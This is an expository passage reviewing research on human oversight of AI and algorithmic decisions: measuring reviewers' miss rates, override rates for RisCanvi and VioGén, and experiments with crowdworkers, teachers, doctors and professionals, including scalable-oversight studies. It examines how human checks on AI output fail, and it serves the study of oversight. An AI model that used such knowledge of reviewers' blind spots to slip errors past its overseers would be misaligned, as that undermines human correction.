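A small number of seeds gives a poor estimate of a reviewer's miss rate. A reviewer who misses 30% of errors overall could easily miss anywhere from 10% to 50% of 20 seeds. With 100 seeds, the likely range narrows to roughly 21% to 39%. If one proposal in 100 is a seed and a reviewer checks 50 proposals a day, the reviewer needs 40 working days to see 20 seeds. Measuring a large pool of reviewers is therefore much easier than ranking its members.

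Seeded errors also have to resemble the system's real mistakes. Gaube and colleagues note that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are as well as on the overseer's ability. One of the Lowell essays was off by a single point, while another had a zero instead of a six. A test of only zeros on good essays would make reviewers look better than they are. Seeding too many errors would also distort the result, because people who often find mistakes may come to expect them and object more readily.

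In a blind second review, another qualified person judges the same case without seeing the AI's proposal or the first reviewer's decision. This method finds the system's real errors. The sample must include proposals that the first reviewer accepted, since all the errors that reviewer missed are among them. Appeals and complaints make a poor sample, because people rarely complain about a mistake in their favour.

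Blind review also needs large samples, and the second reviewer can make mistakes. Reviewer A accepted 840 proposals, of which 30 were wrong, so a second review of one in ten would find about three missed errors. A second reviewer who checked all 840 and wrongly disputed 5% of the 810 correct ones would raise about 40 false disputes, more than the 30 genuine errors. Someone else would have to settle each disagreement before the institution blamed A. If both reviewers have the same training and blind spots, they may agree on a wrong answer, so the composition of the checking team also affects the measurement.

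Reviewers who know about either method may behave differently. If a manager announces a test for next week, reviewers will probably be more careful that week, and the result will overstate their usual scrutiny. They may also learn to recognise the seeds, for instance because old essays refer to old news, and then watch for seeds instead of errors. Secret tests avoid this at first, but staff who discover one may feel tricked by their employer. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that seeding goes on all the time, but not which cases are seeds. Any extra care is then part of their normal work, so the measurement remains fair and the public benefits.

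### Override rates in the field

Published figures from working systems mostly show how often people override the algorithm or how often they agree with it. One of the best-known concerns RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate risks such as reoffending or breaking the terms of a furlough. According to the Spanish magazine Telos, La Vanguardia reported in December 2021 that staff had contradicted the algorithm in only 3.2% of 89,638 uses since its introduction. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, published about eleven years after the tool was introduced, the justice department official Jordi Camps said that the algorithm's result matched the decision of the staff who validate it "in 95% of cases, if not more".

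It is unclear which uses of RisCanvi La Vanguardia's figure covers. Dribia's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the tool, counted 174,874 screening and full assessments between 2010 and 2021, nearly twice as many. If the newspaper left out some kinds of assessment, the true override rate could be higher or lower.

VioGén has a similar rate of agreement. The German project reframe[Tech], which works on algorithms and the common good, reports that a 2014 study found police officers kept the automatic score in 95% of cases. It also reports that officers can manually raise a score if they see a higher risk. If they cannot also lower it, the override rate includes only upward corrections.

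Staff in other places depart from a risk score much more often. According to an undated statement in Canada's Parliament, on openparliament.ca, the custody rating scale in federal prisons agrees 75% of the time with the security level that prisoners finally receive. For Black prisoners, staff chose a lower level than the scale in 16% of cases and a higher one in 9%. These figures weaken the claim that prison staff will always follow a risk score, but they do not show whether the changes were improvements, and the scale is not an AI system.

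In a socio-legal article on VioGén and RisCanvi, Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals to disregard their own judgment. This may be true, but a low override rate cannot establish it. If 32 of 1,000 proposals are wrong, a reviewer who rejects only those 32 has an override rate of 3.2%, and so does a reviewer who rejects 32 at random and catches about one error on average.

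Following RisCanvi may often be sensible. Antonio Andrés Pueyo, one of its creators, told Euronews (2024) that the tool reduces the justice department's errors in releasing prisoners who could reoffend. Some experimental evidence also supports following it. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked professionals and non-experts to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison for a new crime, with and without help from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. They reported in a 2022 version of the paper that the algorithm's help systematically made predictions more accurate. However, Pueyo co-wrote the paper, so the evidence is not fully independent, and the version they tested differs from the one in use.

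Prison staff also supply the information RisCanvi uses, by interviewing the prisoner and scoring up to 43 risk factors, which the program combines into a risk level. A psychologist who thinks a man is dangerous will probably score him accordingly, so the result will tend to match the psychologist's opinion even if the psychologist doesn't defer to the program. Staff could even change a factor's score until the program gave the level they wanted, and this would appear in the records as agreement.

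Reviewers may also notice an error and let it stand. In the Polish employment offices where managers discouraged or prohibited overrides, a low override rate could mean that advisers never checked the system's output, or that they checked it carefully but were afraid to object.

A low override rate is more informative alongside an independent estimate of the error rate, because reviewers cannot correct more errors than the number of proposals they override. If 10% of proposals are wrong and reviewers override only 3%, they must have missed at least 70% of the errors. Dribia's audit allows a rough version of this calculation. On the full RisCanvi scale for violent reoffending, the algorithm had rated 72% of those who later reoffended violently as medium or low risk, and had rated 10% of those who did not as high risk. Since just under 7% reoffended violently, about 14% of the ratings were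 wrong. If staff overrode ratings at the 3.2% rate in La Vanguardia's figure, they must have let at least three-quarters of the wrong ones pass.

Even this would not prove rubber-stamping, because a low-risk prisoner will occasionally commit a violent crime, and nobody reading the file beforehand could have known which one. Outcome data can also hide errors. A prisoner kept inside because of a wrong "high" rating has little chance to prove it wrong, and Dribia's data on reoffending leave out crimes during furloughs and conditional release. Dribia recommends that the prison service systematically record whether each prisoner reoffends, which would at least allow regular checks on the algorithm. To judge the reviewers as well, the service would need to record the algorithm's rating and the final human rating separately for each case.

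An override rate also leaves out people for whom the system made no proposal. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment* (2025) reports that 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022. Of these, 5,785 had no valid RisCanvi assessment at the time, either because staff had not yet done one or because theirs had expired after six months.

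## Reviewers' attitudes towards AI

A reviewer's opinion of AI could affect how readily they object to its proposals, how well they tell wrong proposals from correct ones, or both. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found evidence that sceptics catch more errors than enthusiasts, as most people would probably guess. Their experiment involved 2,784 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. But in another experiment, Greek teachers who had little faith in AI grading still corrected an unfairly harsh grade less when they believed an AI had given it.

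### Checking an AI's reading of emissions tables

Each crowdworker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a claim, attributed to an AI, about one figure in it, such as a company's emissions in 2020 from business travel and other indirect sources. The worker had to mark the claim correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually written the claims by hand, imitating mistakes that a language model had made with similar tables. This let them control which claims were wrong and when they appeared. The correct answers came from experts who had already read the tables.

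Beck and colleagues used the first three tables to influence people's impression of the AI and scored only the other seven. Four of those seven claims were wrong and three were correct.

The researchers measured attitudes a week before the task, in a survey that appeared unrelated to it. It had six questions about AI and automation, each answered on a seven-point scale, and they averaged the answers. Of the 3,187 people in the United States who completed the survey, only 1,230 went on to check the tables. The researchers filled the remaining places with 1,554 people who had not taken the survey, so the findings on attitudes come from fewer than half of the participants.

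Beck and colleagues split the surveyed participants into four groups, from least to most favourable towards AI. The two less favourable groups rejected more claims, missed fewer errors and made more needless overrides than the two more favourable groups, and were more accurate overall. Favourable attitudes were still linked to more missed errors and lower accuracy in a regression that controlled for sex, age, ethnicity, time spent and task version. People who had not taken the survey performed much like those who favoured AI, which raises a question about whom this kind of work attracts.

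Beck and colleagues call attitudes towards AI the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic traits. This ranks attitudes only against the other factors they measured, so the effect may still be small. They plot the differences between the groups but give no percentages in the text. In the 2025 version, they described the behaviour of participants favourable towards AI as "dangerous overreliance". In the version published in the Harvard Data Science Review in April 2026, they say only that these participants accepted incorrect suggestions more often, which is closer to what the experiment can support.

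How often participants caught an error also depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of claims with a slip in the digits and about 77% of those that gave a figure for the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could recognise only by understanding the rules for which values count. Only 21% accepted a correct claim about BlackBerry, because this required knowing that there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity. Someone without that knowledge could get the claim wrong however suspicious of AI they were. If this was one of the three correct claims that counted towards the scores, as seems likely, many of the "needless overrides" came from a gap in knowledge.

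### Extra work, early errors and a bonus

Beck and colleagues also varied the task in three ways and randomly assigned participants to the versions. This makes it reasonable to attribute a difference between versions to the change in the task, but it is much harder to attribute the difference between sceptics and enthusiasts to their attitudes.

In one version, people who marked a claim as incorrect had to type in the right value, while in the other they could move on without doing so. Those who had to enter a correction objected less often, so they missed more errors but also made fewer needless overrides. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% versus 66% (p = 0.028), but this difference did not hold up in the regression. The extra step apparently made people more reluctant to object, whether or not the claim was wrong.

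Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the proposals and another correct those the first group rejects. In essay scoring, for example, one scorer could flag a suspicious grade and pass the essay to a colleague. This would remove the reviewer's reason to avoid objecting, but the institution would have to pay for the second scorer.

The first three claims were all wrong for half of the participants and all correct for the other half. This made no clear difference to how people handled the next seven. The researchers had expected early impressions to last, citing Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), who found that people turn away from algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform humans. Perhaps some of the crowdworkers didn't notice the early errors and so had no reason to think worse of the AI. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may have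 arrived with firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table afresh.

Finally, half of the participants were told that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of the £1.95 that everyone earned. The bonus offer had no meaningful effect on accuracy either. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or people may already have been doing their best at a task that was too hard for them. The result is weak evidence about paid reviewers in general, since nobody in the experiment risked losing a job or displeasing a manager.

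### When scepticism pays

The experiment was unusually favourable to people who object a lot, because four of the seven scored claims were wrong. Few institutions would keep a system with that error rate. Someone who rejected every claim would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for someone who accepted every claim.

A sceptic could do better in such a test just by having a lower threshold for objecting. The table compares two invented reviewers with the same sensitivity (a d′ of about 1.1) but different thresholds.

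| | Favourable reviewer | Sceptical reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals rejected | 60% | 70% |
| Correct proposals rejected | 20% | 28% |
| Accuracy if 4 in 7 proposals are wrong | 69% | 71% |
| Accuracy if 1 in 10 proposals is wrong | 78% | 72% |

The sceptic is more accurate in conditions like the experiment's but less accurate with a better system that is right 90% of the time. In 1,000 of that system's proposals, the sceptic would catch ten more errors but make 72 more needless overrides. An institution should still prefer the sceptic if a missed error does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless override. This could be true of VioGén's risk scores but probably not of emissions tables.

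The sceptics' higher accuracy in the experiment may partly reflect closer checking, not just a greater readiness to object. Participants who had to type in the right value objected less often than the others, as the AI enthusiasts did, but the regression shows no loss of accuracy for them. Objecting less therefore did not automatically lower accuracy in this task. This evidence is only suggestive, and settling the question would require calculating d′ for each attitude group, preferably with far more than seven claims per person.

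### Does the attitude cause the scrutiny?

Beck and colleagues measured attitudes towards AI but could not assign them, so another trait, most obviously a generally suspicious temperament, could explain both the scepticism and the better checking. Someone who doubts everything they read would presumably score low on a survey about AI and also catch more errors in a table, whether a person or an AI had filled it in. The experiment did not test claims that came from a person, so it cannot separate distrust of AI from general distrust.

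Skill could also be a factor, since people who are good with numbers may be more sceptical of AI, and the regression did not control for education or numeracy. But skill alone does not explain the results well. Someone who reads tables well should make fewer mistakes of both kinds, but the sceptics made more needless overrides.

Checking AI output could also shape reviewers' attitudes towards AI. The participants were experienced crowdworkers, with a median of 523 earlier tasks on the platform, and some may have become sceptical because they had caught many AI mistakes in previous work. Measuring attitudes a week before the task does not rule this out, because that experience would have come before the measurement.

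A survey of attitudes towards AI may also partly measure what people know about it. According to Beck and colleagues, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied decisions in national security contexts and found that people's knowledge of AI and the difficulty of the task influence whether they lean towards AI aversion or automation bias.

An institution choosing among applicants needs only a trait that predicts good checking, and the reason for the link matters less. But if it wants to improve checking by making its current reviewers more sceptical, the attitude itself has to cause better checking. To test this, researchers could give a random half of the reviewers an accurate account of the system's past failures, confirm that their attitudes had changed, and compare both kinds of error in the two halves. The closest Beck and colleagues came to this test was including three early errors in their experiment,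 which had no clear effect.

Choosing reviewers by attitude is also difficult because job applicants would soon guess which answers the employer wanted. The crowdworkers had no reason to shade their answers, since they didn't know the survey was connected to the later task.

Beck and colleagues would prefer to measure attitudes in advance and choose reviewers with diverse attitudes, rather than hire only sceptics. If this is impossible, they suggest recruiting a large, demographically varied group in the hope that attitudes vary too. This fallback looks weak, since they found that attitudes predicted performance better than demographics did. Diversity also has limited value when each case goes to one reviewer. A pool of sceptics and enthusiasts may have a reasonable average error rate, but whether a wrong proposal is caught still depends on which reviewer gets the case.

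Beck and colleagues also worry about AI researchers who evaluate their own systems. Such researchers probably think well of AI, and if the experiment's pattern holds for them, they will overlook errors that an outsider would catch. This is plausible, but the experiment is only indirect evidence for it, because the participants were crowdworkers reading emissions tables. AI researchers know much more about how their systems fail, and their reputations are at stake.

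### Teachers who distrust AI and accept its harsh grades

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed teachers student work with a wrong grade, which they attributed at random to either a colleague or an AI system. According to the news site Silicon Canals, 1,339 teachers in Greece took part, and each saw one exercise in their own subject.

The exercise had five parts, and a checklist showed which ones the student had answered correctly. The suggested grade was always five out of ten. For some teachers, the student had four parts right and deserved an eight, so the grade was harsh. For others, the student had only one part right and deserved a two, so it was generous. The teacher then entered their own grade, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair one. Silicon Canals gives these average distances:

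| | Grade from a colleague | Grade from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the grade was harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI stayed further from the fair grade than other teachers did. Goulas and colleagues estimate that the gap was 0.30 points, or 22%, larger for these teachers (p = 0.003), after adjusting for other differences between the teachers. The unadjusted averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. When the grade was generous, the label made no detectable difference (p = 0.685).

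The label therefore had a real but fairly small effect. The much larger problem was that teachers stayed too close to the grade they were given, whether it came from the AI or a colleague. They could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers, yet even when shown a colleague's harsh grade, they ended up 1.4 points away from the fair one on average. The headline of Monash University's press release, *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, goes further than the results, because teachers did not trust the AI's generous grades any more than a colleague's.

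The teachers expressed little trust in AI. Silicon Canals reports that, on a scale from −5 to +5, their answers averaged 0.03 for the belief that AI can grade fairly, −1.03 for willingness to let it grade, and −1.33 for the view that doing so would be ethical. Monash University reports that 48% nevertheless used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons, though only 16% urged colleagues to adopt them.

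In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) reports an interview in which Megalokonomou told the psychology news site PsyPost, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant; if anything, it went the other way." The first half of her remark is fair as a description of the teachers as a group, who on average were lukewarm or negative about AI and deferred to its harsh grades. But these averages don't show whether the most distrustful teachers corrected more or less than the least distrustful ones. Beck and colleagues made that comparison between individuals and found more vigilance among the sceptics, which is compatible with the group result.

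How distrust of AI affects scrutiny also depends on what people distrust. Some teachers explained their reservations in an open comment box, and Silicon Canals reports that three in four of these comments concerned moral or ethical blind spots, such as an AI's failure to consider that a student was ill, while one in four concerned technical limits. A teacher could easily think that a machine shouldn't grade children but is good at adding up marks. That teacher would count as a sceptic on many surveys but would have little reason to recheck the total.

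Goulas and colleagues think that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. Teachers rated whoever had given the grade on ability, comprehension, fairness, intent and responsibility. In a statistical analysis, perceived ability and responsibility explained more than half of the effect of the AI label on harsh grades. Dolan writes that teachers saw the harsh AI as highly able, but Silicon Canals reports that they rated AI below a colleague whether or not it was harsh, with a smaller gap on ability when it was.

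The ratings are weak evidence about motives because teachers gave them after entering their own grade. Silicon Canals points out that someone who has just left a grade unchanged has a reason to speak well of the grader. Goulas and colleagues treat this part of their analysis as suggestive.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* emphasises that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Of these traits, confidence with technology is the closest to a favourable attitude towards AI, so the result seems to agree with Beck and colleagues. According to Silicon Canals, the AI label added 0.49 points to the distance among teachers who rated their technological literacy highly, and a small amount, indistinguishable from zero, among the rest. However, some of the confidence intervals overlap, and Goulas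 and colleagues caution that they have not established a difference between the groups. Even if both groups behave alike, a result can by chance be significant in one and not in the other.

It is also unclear whether the researchers planned to compare harsh and generous errors. *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations* (Goulas and Megalokonomou, 2024), which appears to be the public registration of this trial, gives a planned sample of 600 teachers but mentions neither type of error. The researchers may have specified the comparison in documents that are not public. Since the main finding depends on it, repeating the experiment with the comparison specified in advance would be valuable.

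The task was deliberately easy, so that a failure to correct the grade would reflect reluctance to overrule its source rather than difficulty finding the error. Real grading is usually more ambiguous, and teachers do it under time pressure, which could make them rely more on the AI or more on their own judgment. But whether an error is harsh or generous should matter to anyone who tests reviewers. The Massachusetts scoring engine made a harsh error when it gave a good essay a zero, and the Greek teachers were less willing to correct errors of that kind. A school authority that tested its scorers only with generous errors could wrongly conclude that they treat the engine as they would a colleague.

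### Reviewers who treat AI and people alike

In other settings, people seem to review an AI much as they would a person. *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2026) describes a completed first study in which either a person or an AI decided how to redistribute money between workers. Impartial reviewers with incomplete information about the case could overrule the decision. They intervened in roughly a third of cases and were no more likely to overrule an AI than a person. Their beliefs about how the AI made its decisions did not affect how often they intervened.

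This result counts against a widespread AI aversion, at least for this task. It is less informative about individual attitudes, because the average could show no difference even if half of the reviewers overruled the AI more often than they would a person and the other half did so less often. The study also cannot show who caught more errors, since people disagree about what a fair division of money is.

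Reviewers may hesitate to accept an AI's decision because they don't know how it decided, or because they dislike leaving such decisions to an algorithm at all. The first study couldn't separate these effects because its reviewers had incomplete information. Paoli designed a second study to isolate the dislike. In each pair of workers, one receives an extra $4, either for better performance or by luck. A person or an AI then lets that worker keep the money or splits it evenly between the two. This time the reviewer knows whether the money came from merit or luck, and can pay $0.30 to switch to the other division. For example, a reviewer who thinks lucky winnings should be shared can tell that a decision to let the winner keep them is unfair by that standard, whether a person or an AI made it.

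Paoli planned to collect responses from 300 people in the United States between 27 August and 12 September 2026, and the registration runs until March 2027. Each person judges four decisions by people and four by AI. Paoli calculated that this design gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 4.9 percentage points in how often reviewers overrule human and AI decisions, so the study could easily miss a smaller difference. The public plan includes a measure of each reviewer's view of fairness but not of their attitude towards AI, so the study will probably not show whether AI sceptics and enthusiasts behave differently.

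Reviewers' opinions of the people affected by a decision may matter as well as their opinions of AI. *Human-in-the-Loop Oversight of AI is Compromised by Political Preferences* reports three experiments in which 5,798 participants oversaw decisions about financial support for locals and immigrants. It concludes that political preferences compromise this oversight. A reviewer could be neutral about AI and still check its proposals more carefully for one group than for another.

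Reviewers can also give an AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that giving professional radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their performance on average. This was partly because the radiologists underweighted the predictions, and partly because they treated the predictions and their own information as independent evidence when the two overlapped. A hospital with radiologists like these would gain little from recruiting people who are even more sceptical of AI. It might do better to teach its staff to recognise when the AI's prediction adds information they don't already have.

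## Reviewers' expertise and values

An institution that cannot choose reviewers by their attitude to AI can still choose them by their expertise, since a licence or degree is easy to check. Experiments with doctors only partly support the common expectation that a doctor will catch medical errors that a layperson would miss. Some doctors followed wrong AI output too readily, and others gave useful output too little weight.

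### Doctors and a meaningless label

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether medical training protects people from a faulty classification. They asked 105 doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients, one after another, who all had the same invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels meant nothing, because in both groups 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered.

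At the end, the doctors rated from 0 to 100 how well the drug worked for each group. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. In a second experiment with 118 other doctors, the recovery rate was 70% with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share treated | 89% | 56% |
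| Experiment 1: average rating (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Experiment 2: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: average rating (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the second, more worrying experiment, the doctors left an average of about 19 of the 30 "low sensitivity" patients untreated, and would have seen about 13 of those recover anyway. They still rated the useless drug as moderately effective for that group and more effective for the other group.

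Anonymous internet users had shown the same pattern in an earlier version of the task, so being a doctor doesn't seem to have helped. The comparison is loose because Vinas and colleagues did not test doctors and laypeople side by side, and the earlier version did not present the labels as an AI's work. The doctors' attitudes towards AI made no significant difference to whom they treated.

Because the disease was invented, the doctors also could not use most of their expertise. A doctor who knew the disease might have found a label implausible given the patient's history, but these patients had no history. Vinas and colleagues add that doctors learn to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to, and that the participants probably assumed someone had validated the system. This is a fair defence of treating patients according to the label at first, but a weaker one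 of the final ratings, which the doctors could have based on the recoveries they had just seen. Doctors with research training might have done better, but the experiments did not test this.

### A heart-sound classifier that fails

Medical knowledge had more chance to help in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. According to Neely's *A human in the loop is not a control* (2026), 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI whose reliability the researchers lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

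At the start, the physicians would have done better by accepting every answer from the AI. In the last block, when every AI answer was wrong, they did far better than the AI but still got about 42% of cases wrong. The faulty AI may not explain all of these mistakes, because the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues in that block.

The physicians were 58% accurate when the AI was always wrong, so they rejected more than half of its answers. Yet only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. Many physicians must have repeatedly disagreed with the AI without concluding that it was failing. Somebody has to recognise and report the fault before anyone can switch the system off. Neely reports that the researchers favour monitoring by the organisation, which can see patterns across thousands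 of decisions.

The trial also tested cognitive forcing, a popular remedy in which the reviewer forms a view before seeing the AI's answer. It did not improve performance. In the final block, physicians who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Perhaps some who decided first made a mistake, then felt reassured when the AI made the same one. But Neely gives no margin of error, and with so few physicians the gap could be partly due to chance. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail this abruptly.

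### Danish doctors and a useful signal

Doctors in Denmark made the opposite mistake. In *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 primary care physicians six written cases of patients with a possible urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection, saw a positive or negative result, and revised their estimate. Huang and colleagues randomly described the result as coming from either a dipstick (a urine test these doctors use routinely) or an AI tool's prediction based on the patient's records.

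The stated accuracy was the same in both cases. The dipstick and the AI each had a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that they detected 80% of infections, and a specificity of 60%, meaning that they correctly cleared 60% of patients without one. Bayes' rule says how far such a result should move an estimate. The doctor multiplies the odds of infection by a likelihood ratio:

- after a positive result, 80% ÷ 40% = 2
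- after a negative result, 20% ÷ 60% = 1/3

A doctor who starts at 50% (odds of 1 to 1) should therefore move up to 67% or down to 25%, regardless of the result's source.

Dipstick results moved the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and AI results moved them by 7.6 points less, a 41% reduction. About a third of the physicians in the AI group hardly changed their estimates in most of their cases, compared with 7% in the dipstick group.

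The physicians were also more cautious about the AI's negative results than its positive ones. The weights that Huang and colleagues estimated imply that a physician whose initial estimate was 50% would typically have moved to about 65% after a positive AI result, which is nearly correct, but only to about 35% after a negative one, when the correct estimate was 25%. After a negative result, physicians in the AI group were 15 percentage points less likely than those in the dipstick group to drop a planned antibiotic prescription.

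Huang and colleagues attribute this to training. Medical students learn that a negative result from a sensitive test helps to rule out a disease. The physicians applied this rule to the dipstick but not to the AI, although they had the same figures for both. Their skill in interpreting test results seems to have depended on the test being familiar.

Later in the survey, some physicians learned that the AI had already accounted for the dipstick result. They still treated a positive dipstick as new evidence, much as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues double-counted overlapping information. In comparable cases, antibiotic prescriptions almost doubled when a redundant positive dipstick accompanied the positive AI result.

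The physicians who ignored the AI would have been hard to identify in advance. Their clinics tended to use less technology, but they prescribed about as well as their colleagues and were not noticeably older. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review article, suggests that clinical experience may make physicians more resistant to machine-generated insights. If so, one might expect older doctors to have ignored the AI more often, but Huang and colleagues found no such pattern.

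The tool was hypothetical and the cases had no true diagnosis, so the study measures how much weight physicians gave the AI, not how many errors they caught. If the tool had been less accurate than its makers claimed, the same caution would have protected patients.

The Danish physicians could draw on their own knowledge of a common infection, while the doctors who treated the invented disease had little to go on besides the label and the recoveries. Experts may defer to an AI when they have nothing else to rely on and discount it when they have relevant knowledge of their own. This would fit both results, but the studies differ in other ways. For instance, only the Danish physicians knew how accurate the AI was supposed to be.

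### Knowing something the model does not

The best reason to appoint experts is that they may know things the AI system does not. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions while chatting with an unreliable language model. They did substantially better than the model alone, and better than people without its help. Bowman and colleagues took this as encouraging for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that may be better at the task than their supervisors.

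*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the transcripts and suggests a less encouraging explanation. On questions of factual knowledge, participants may have answered the ones they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. Those who ended up with the right answer had sent the model fewer messages (4.5 on average versus 5.6), and participants did best when they had asked it nothing. People can outperform a model this way without finding a flaw in its reasoning.

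The transcripts don't prove this, since people probably also ask more about harder questions. The explanation also covers only half of the original result, because Bowman and colleagues included questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. Prior knowledge would have helped little there, and Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy.

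If people did rely on this strategy, it will help less as models improve. In an invented example, a reviewer knows the answers to 40% of the questions for certain and accepts the model's answers to the rest, and the model is equally accurate on both sets.

| Model alone | Model with reviewer | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76% | 16 points |
| 80% | 88% | 8 points |
| 95% | 97% | 2 points |

The reviewer misses 60% of the model's errors in every row, so the gain shrinks only because there are fewer errors to catch. In practice the reviewer would probably do worse, because a better model is likely to have learned most of what the reviewer knows. Its remaining errors will then mostly be on questions the reviewer cannot answer, and the share the reviewer misses will rise towards 100%.

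Reviewers can also be wrong about what they know, and may then make an accurate model's results worse, as the doctor did by overriding DocBot whenever the two disagreed.

An expert's advantage over a model is most likely to shrink where it comes from general knowledge, which the model can learn from text or old records. It is more likely to last where the expert knows facts about the case that the system never receives. The AI tool in the Danish study, for example, worked from patients' histories, while a physician can see current symptoms. A better model would not remove that advantage unless someone entered the symptoms into the system.

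### Checking answers without expertise

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments with people who mostly lacked the relevant knowledge. Each question had two possible answers and was about contract law, evidence law, medicine or Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, gives the details of the first experiment. Each of 192 participants answered four questions and could chat freely with GPT-3.5, which had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants got 55% right alone and 71% after the chat, still below the model's 75%.

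Each participant therefore faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 got that question right. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model switched to the correct answer by itself. In 40, the participant caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from its replies, or did both. Only one person reported already knowing the answer. People can thus expose an error through skilful questioning without expertise in the subject, but only about one in five participants did so here.

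In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received the model's suggestions about what to look up. They scored 73% with the suggestions and 74% without. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Many found nothing that contradicted the answer and took this as confirmation.

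Specialists might have known where to look for the right answers. Recchia and colleagues showed experts in each field the questions the AI had answered wrongly, along with the AI's six research suggestions for each question. On average, the experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A freelancer had no easy way to tell which suggestions these were.

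Participants who reported medical or legal experience did no better than the rest. However, the analysis tested for an advantage across all 48 questions at once, so the questions on law and Lojban could have masked a nurse's advantage on surgery. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that expert judges might be less prone to confirmation bias. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also several generations old, and newer models may make mistakes that are harder or easier to find.

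### Fair and discriminatory recommendations

Reviewers with equal expertise may still want different things from a decision. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) studied this with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers, most of them at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran the main experiment in the summer of 2023.

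First, 528 members of the public played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes as a test of work performance. They also received a loan and decided how much of the proceeds to pay back. The researchers trained AI models to predict how applicants would do. Both the "generic" and the "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, but only the generic models used gender and nationality. The generic models strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

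Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times, with the fair AI, the generic AI or no AI. They earned more if an applicant they chose did more sums or repaid more of the loan. The researchers warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair AI that relying on it would prevent discrimination.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic, discriminatory one. They did not follow either very closely, choosing an applicant only about 55% of the time even when the AI rated that applicant two grades above the other. This limited influence was still enough to change the outcome. Professionals without an AI favoured women, those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

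Gaudeul and colleagues had also asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. Both Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality. Their choices reflected these preferences about equally with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. The researchers had worried that a fair AI might help biased people to discriminate more precisely, but they found no sign of this. If the preferences caused the choices, a body with less biased members would discriminate less whichever system it used. The experiments on financial support for locals and immigrants, in which political preferences compromised oversight, also suggest this.

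Whether a professional who followed the generic AI made a mistake depends on the standard used to judge the decision. The generic models predicted performance correctly in about 92% of cases and the fair ones in about 85%, although the researchers had no separate test data. The professionals' pay depended only on performance. A banker who cares only about repayment has a reason to accept the generic AI's proposal, while one who thinks gender should not count would call the same proposal wrong. An institution therefore has to choose a standard before it can measure missed errors.

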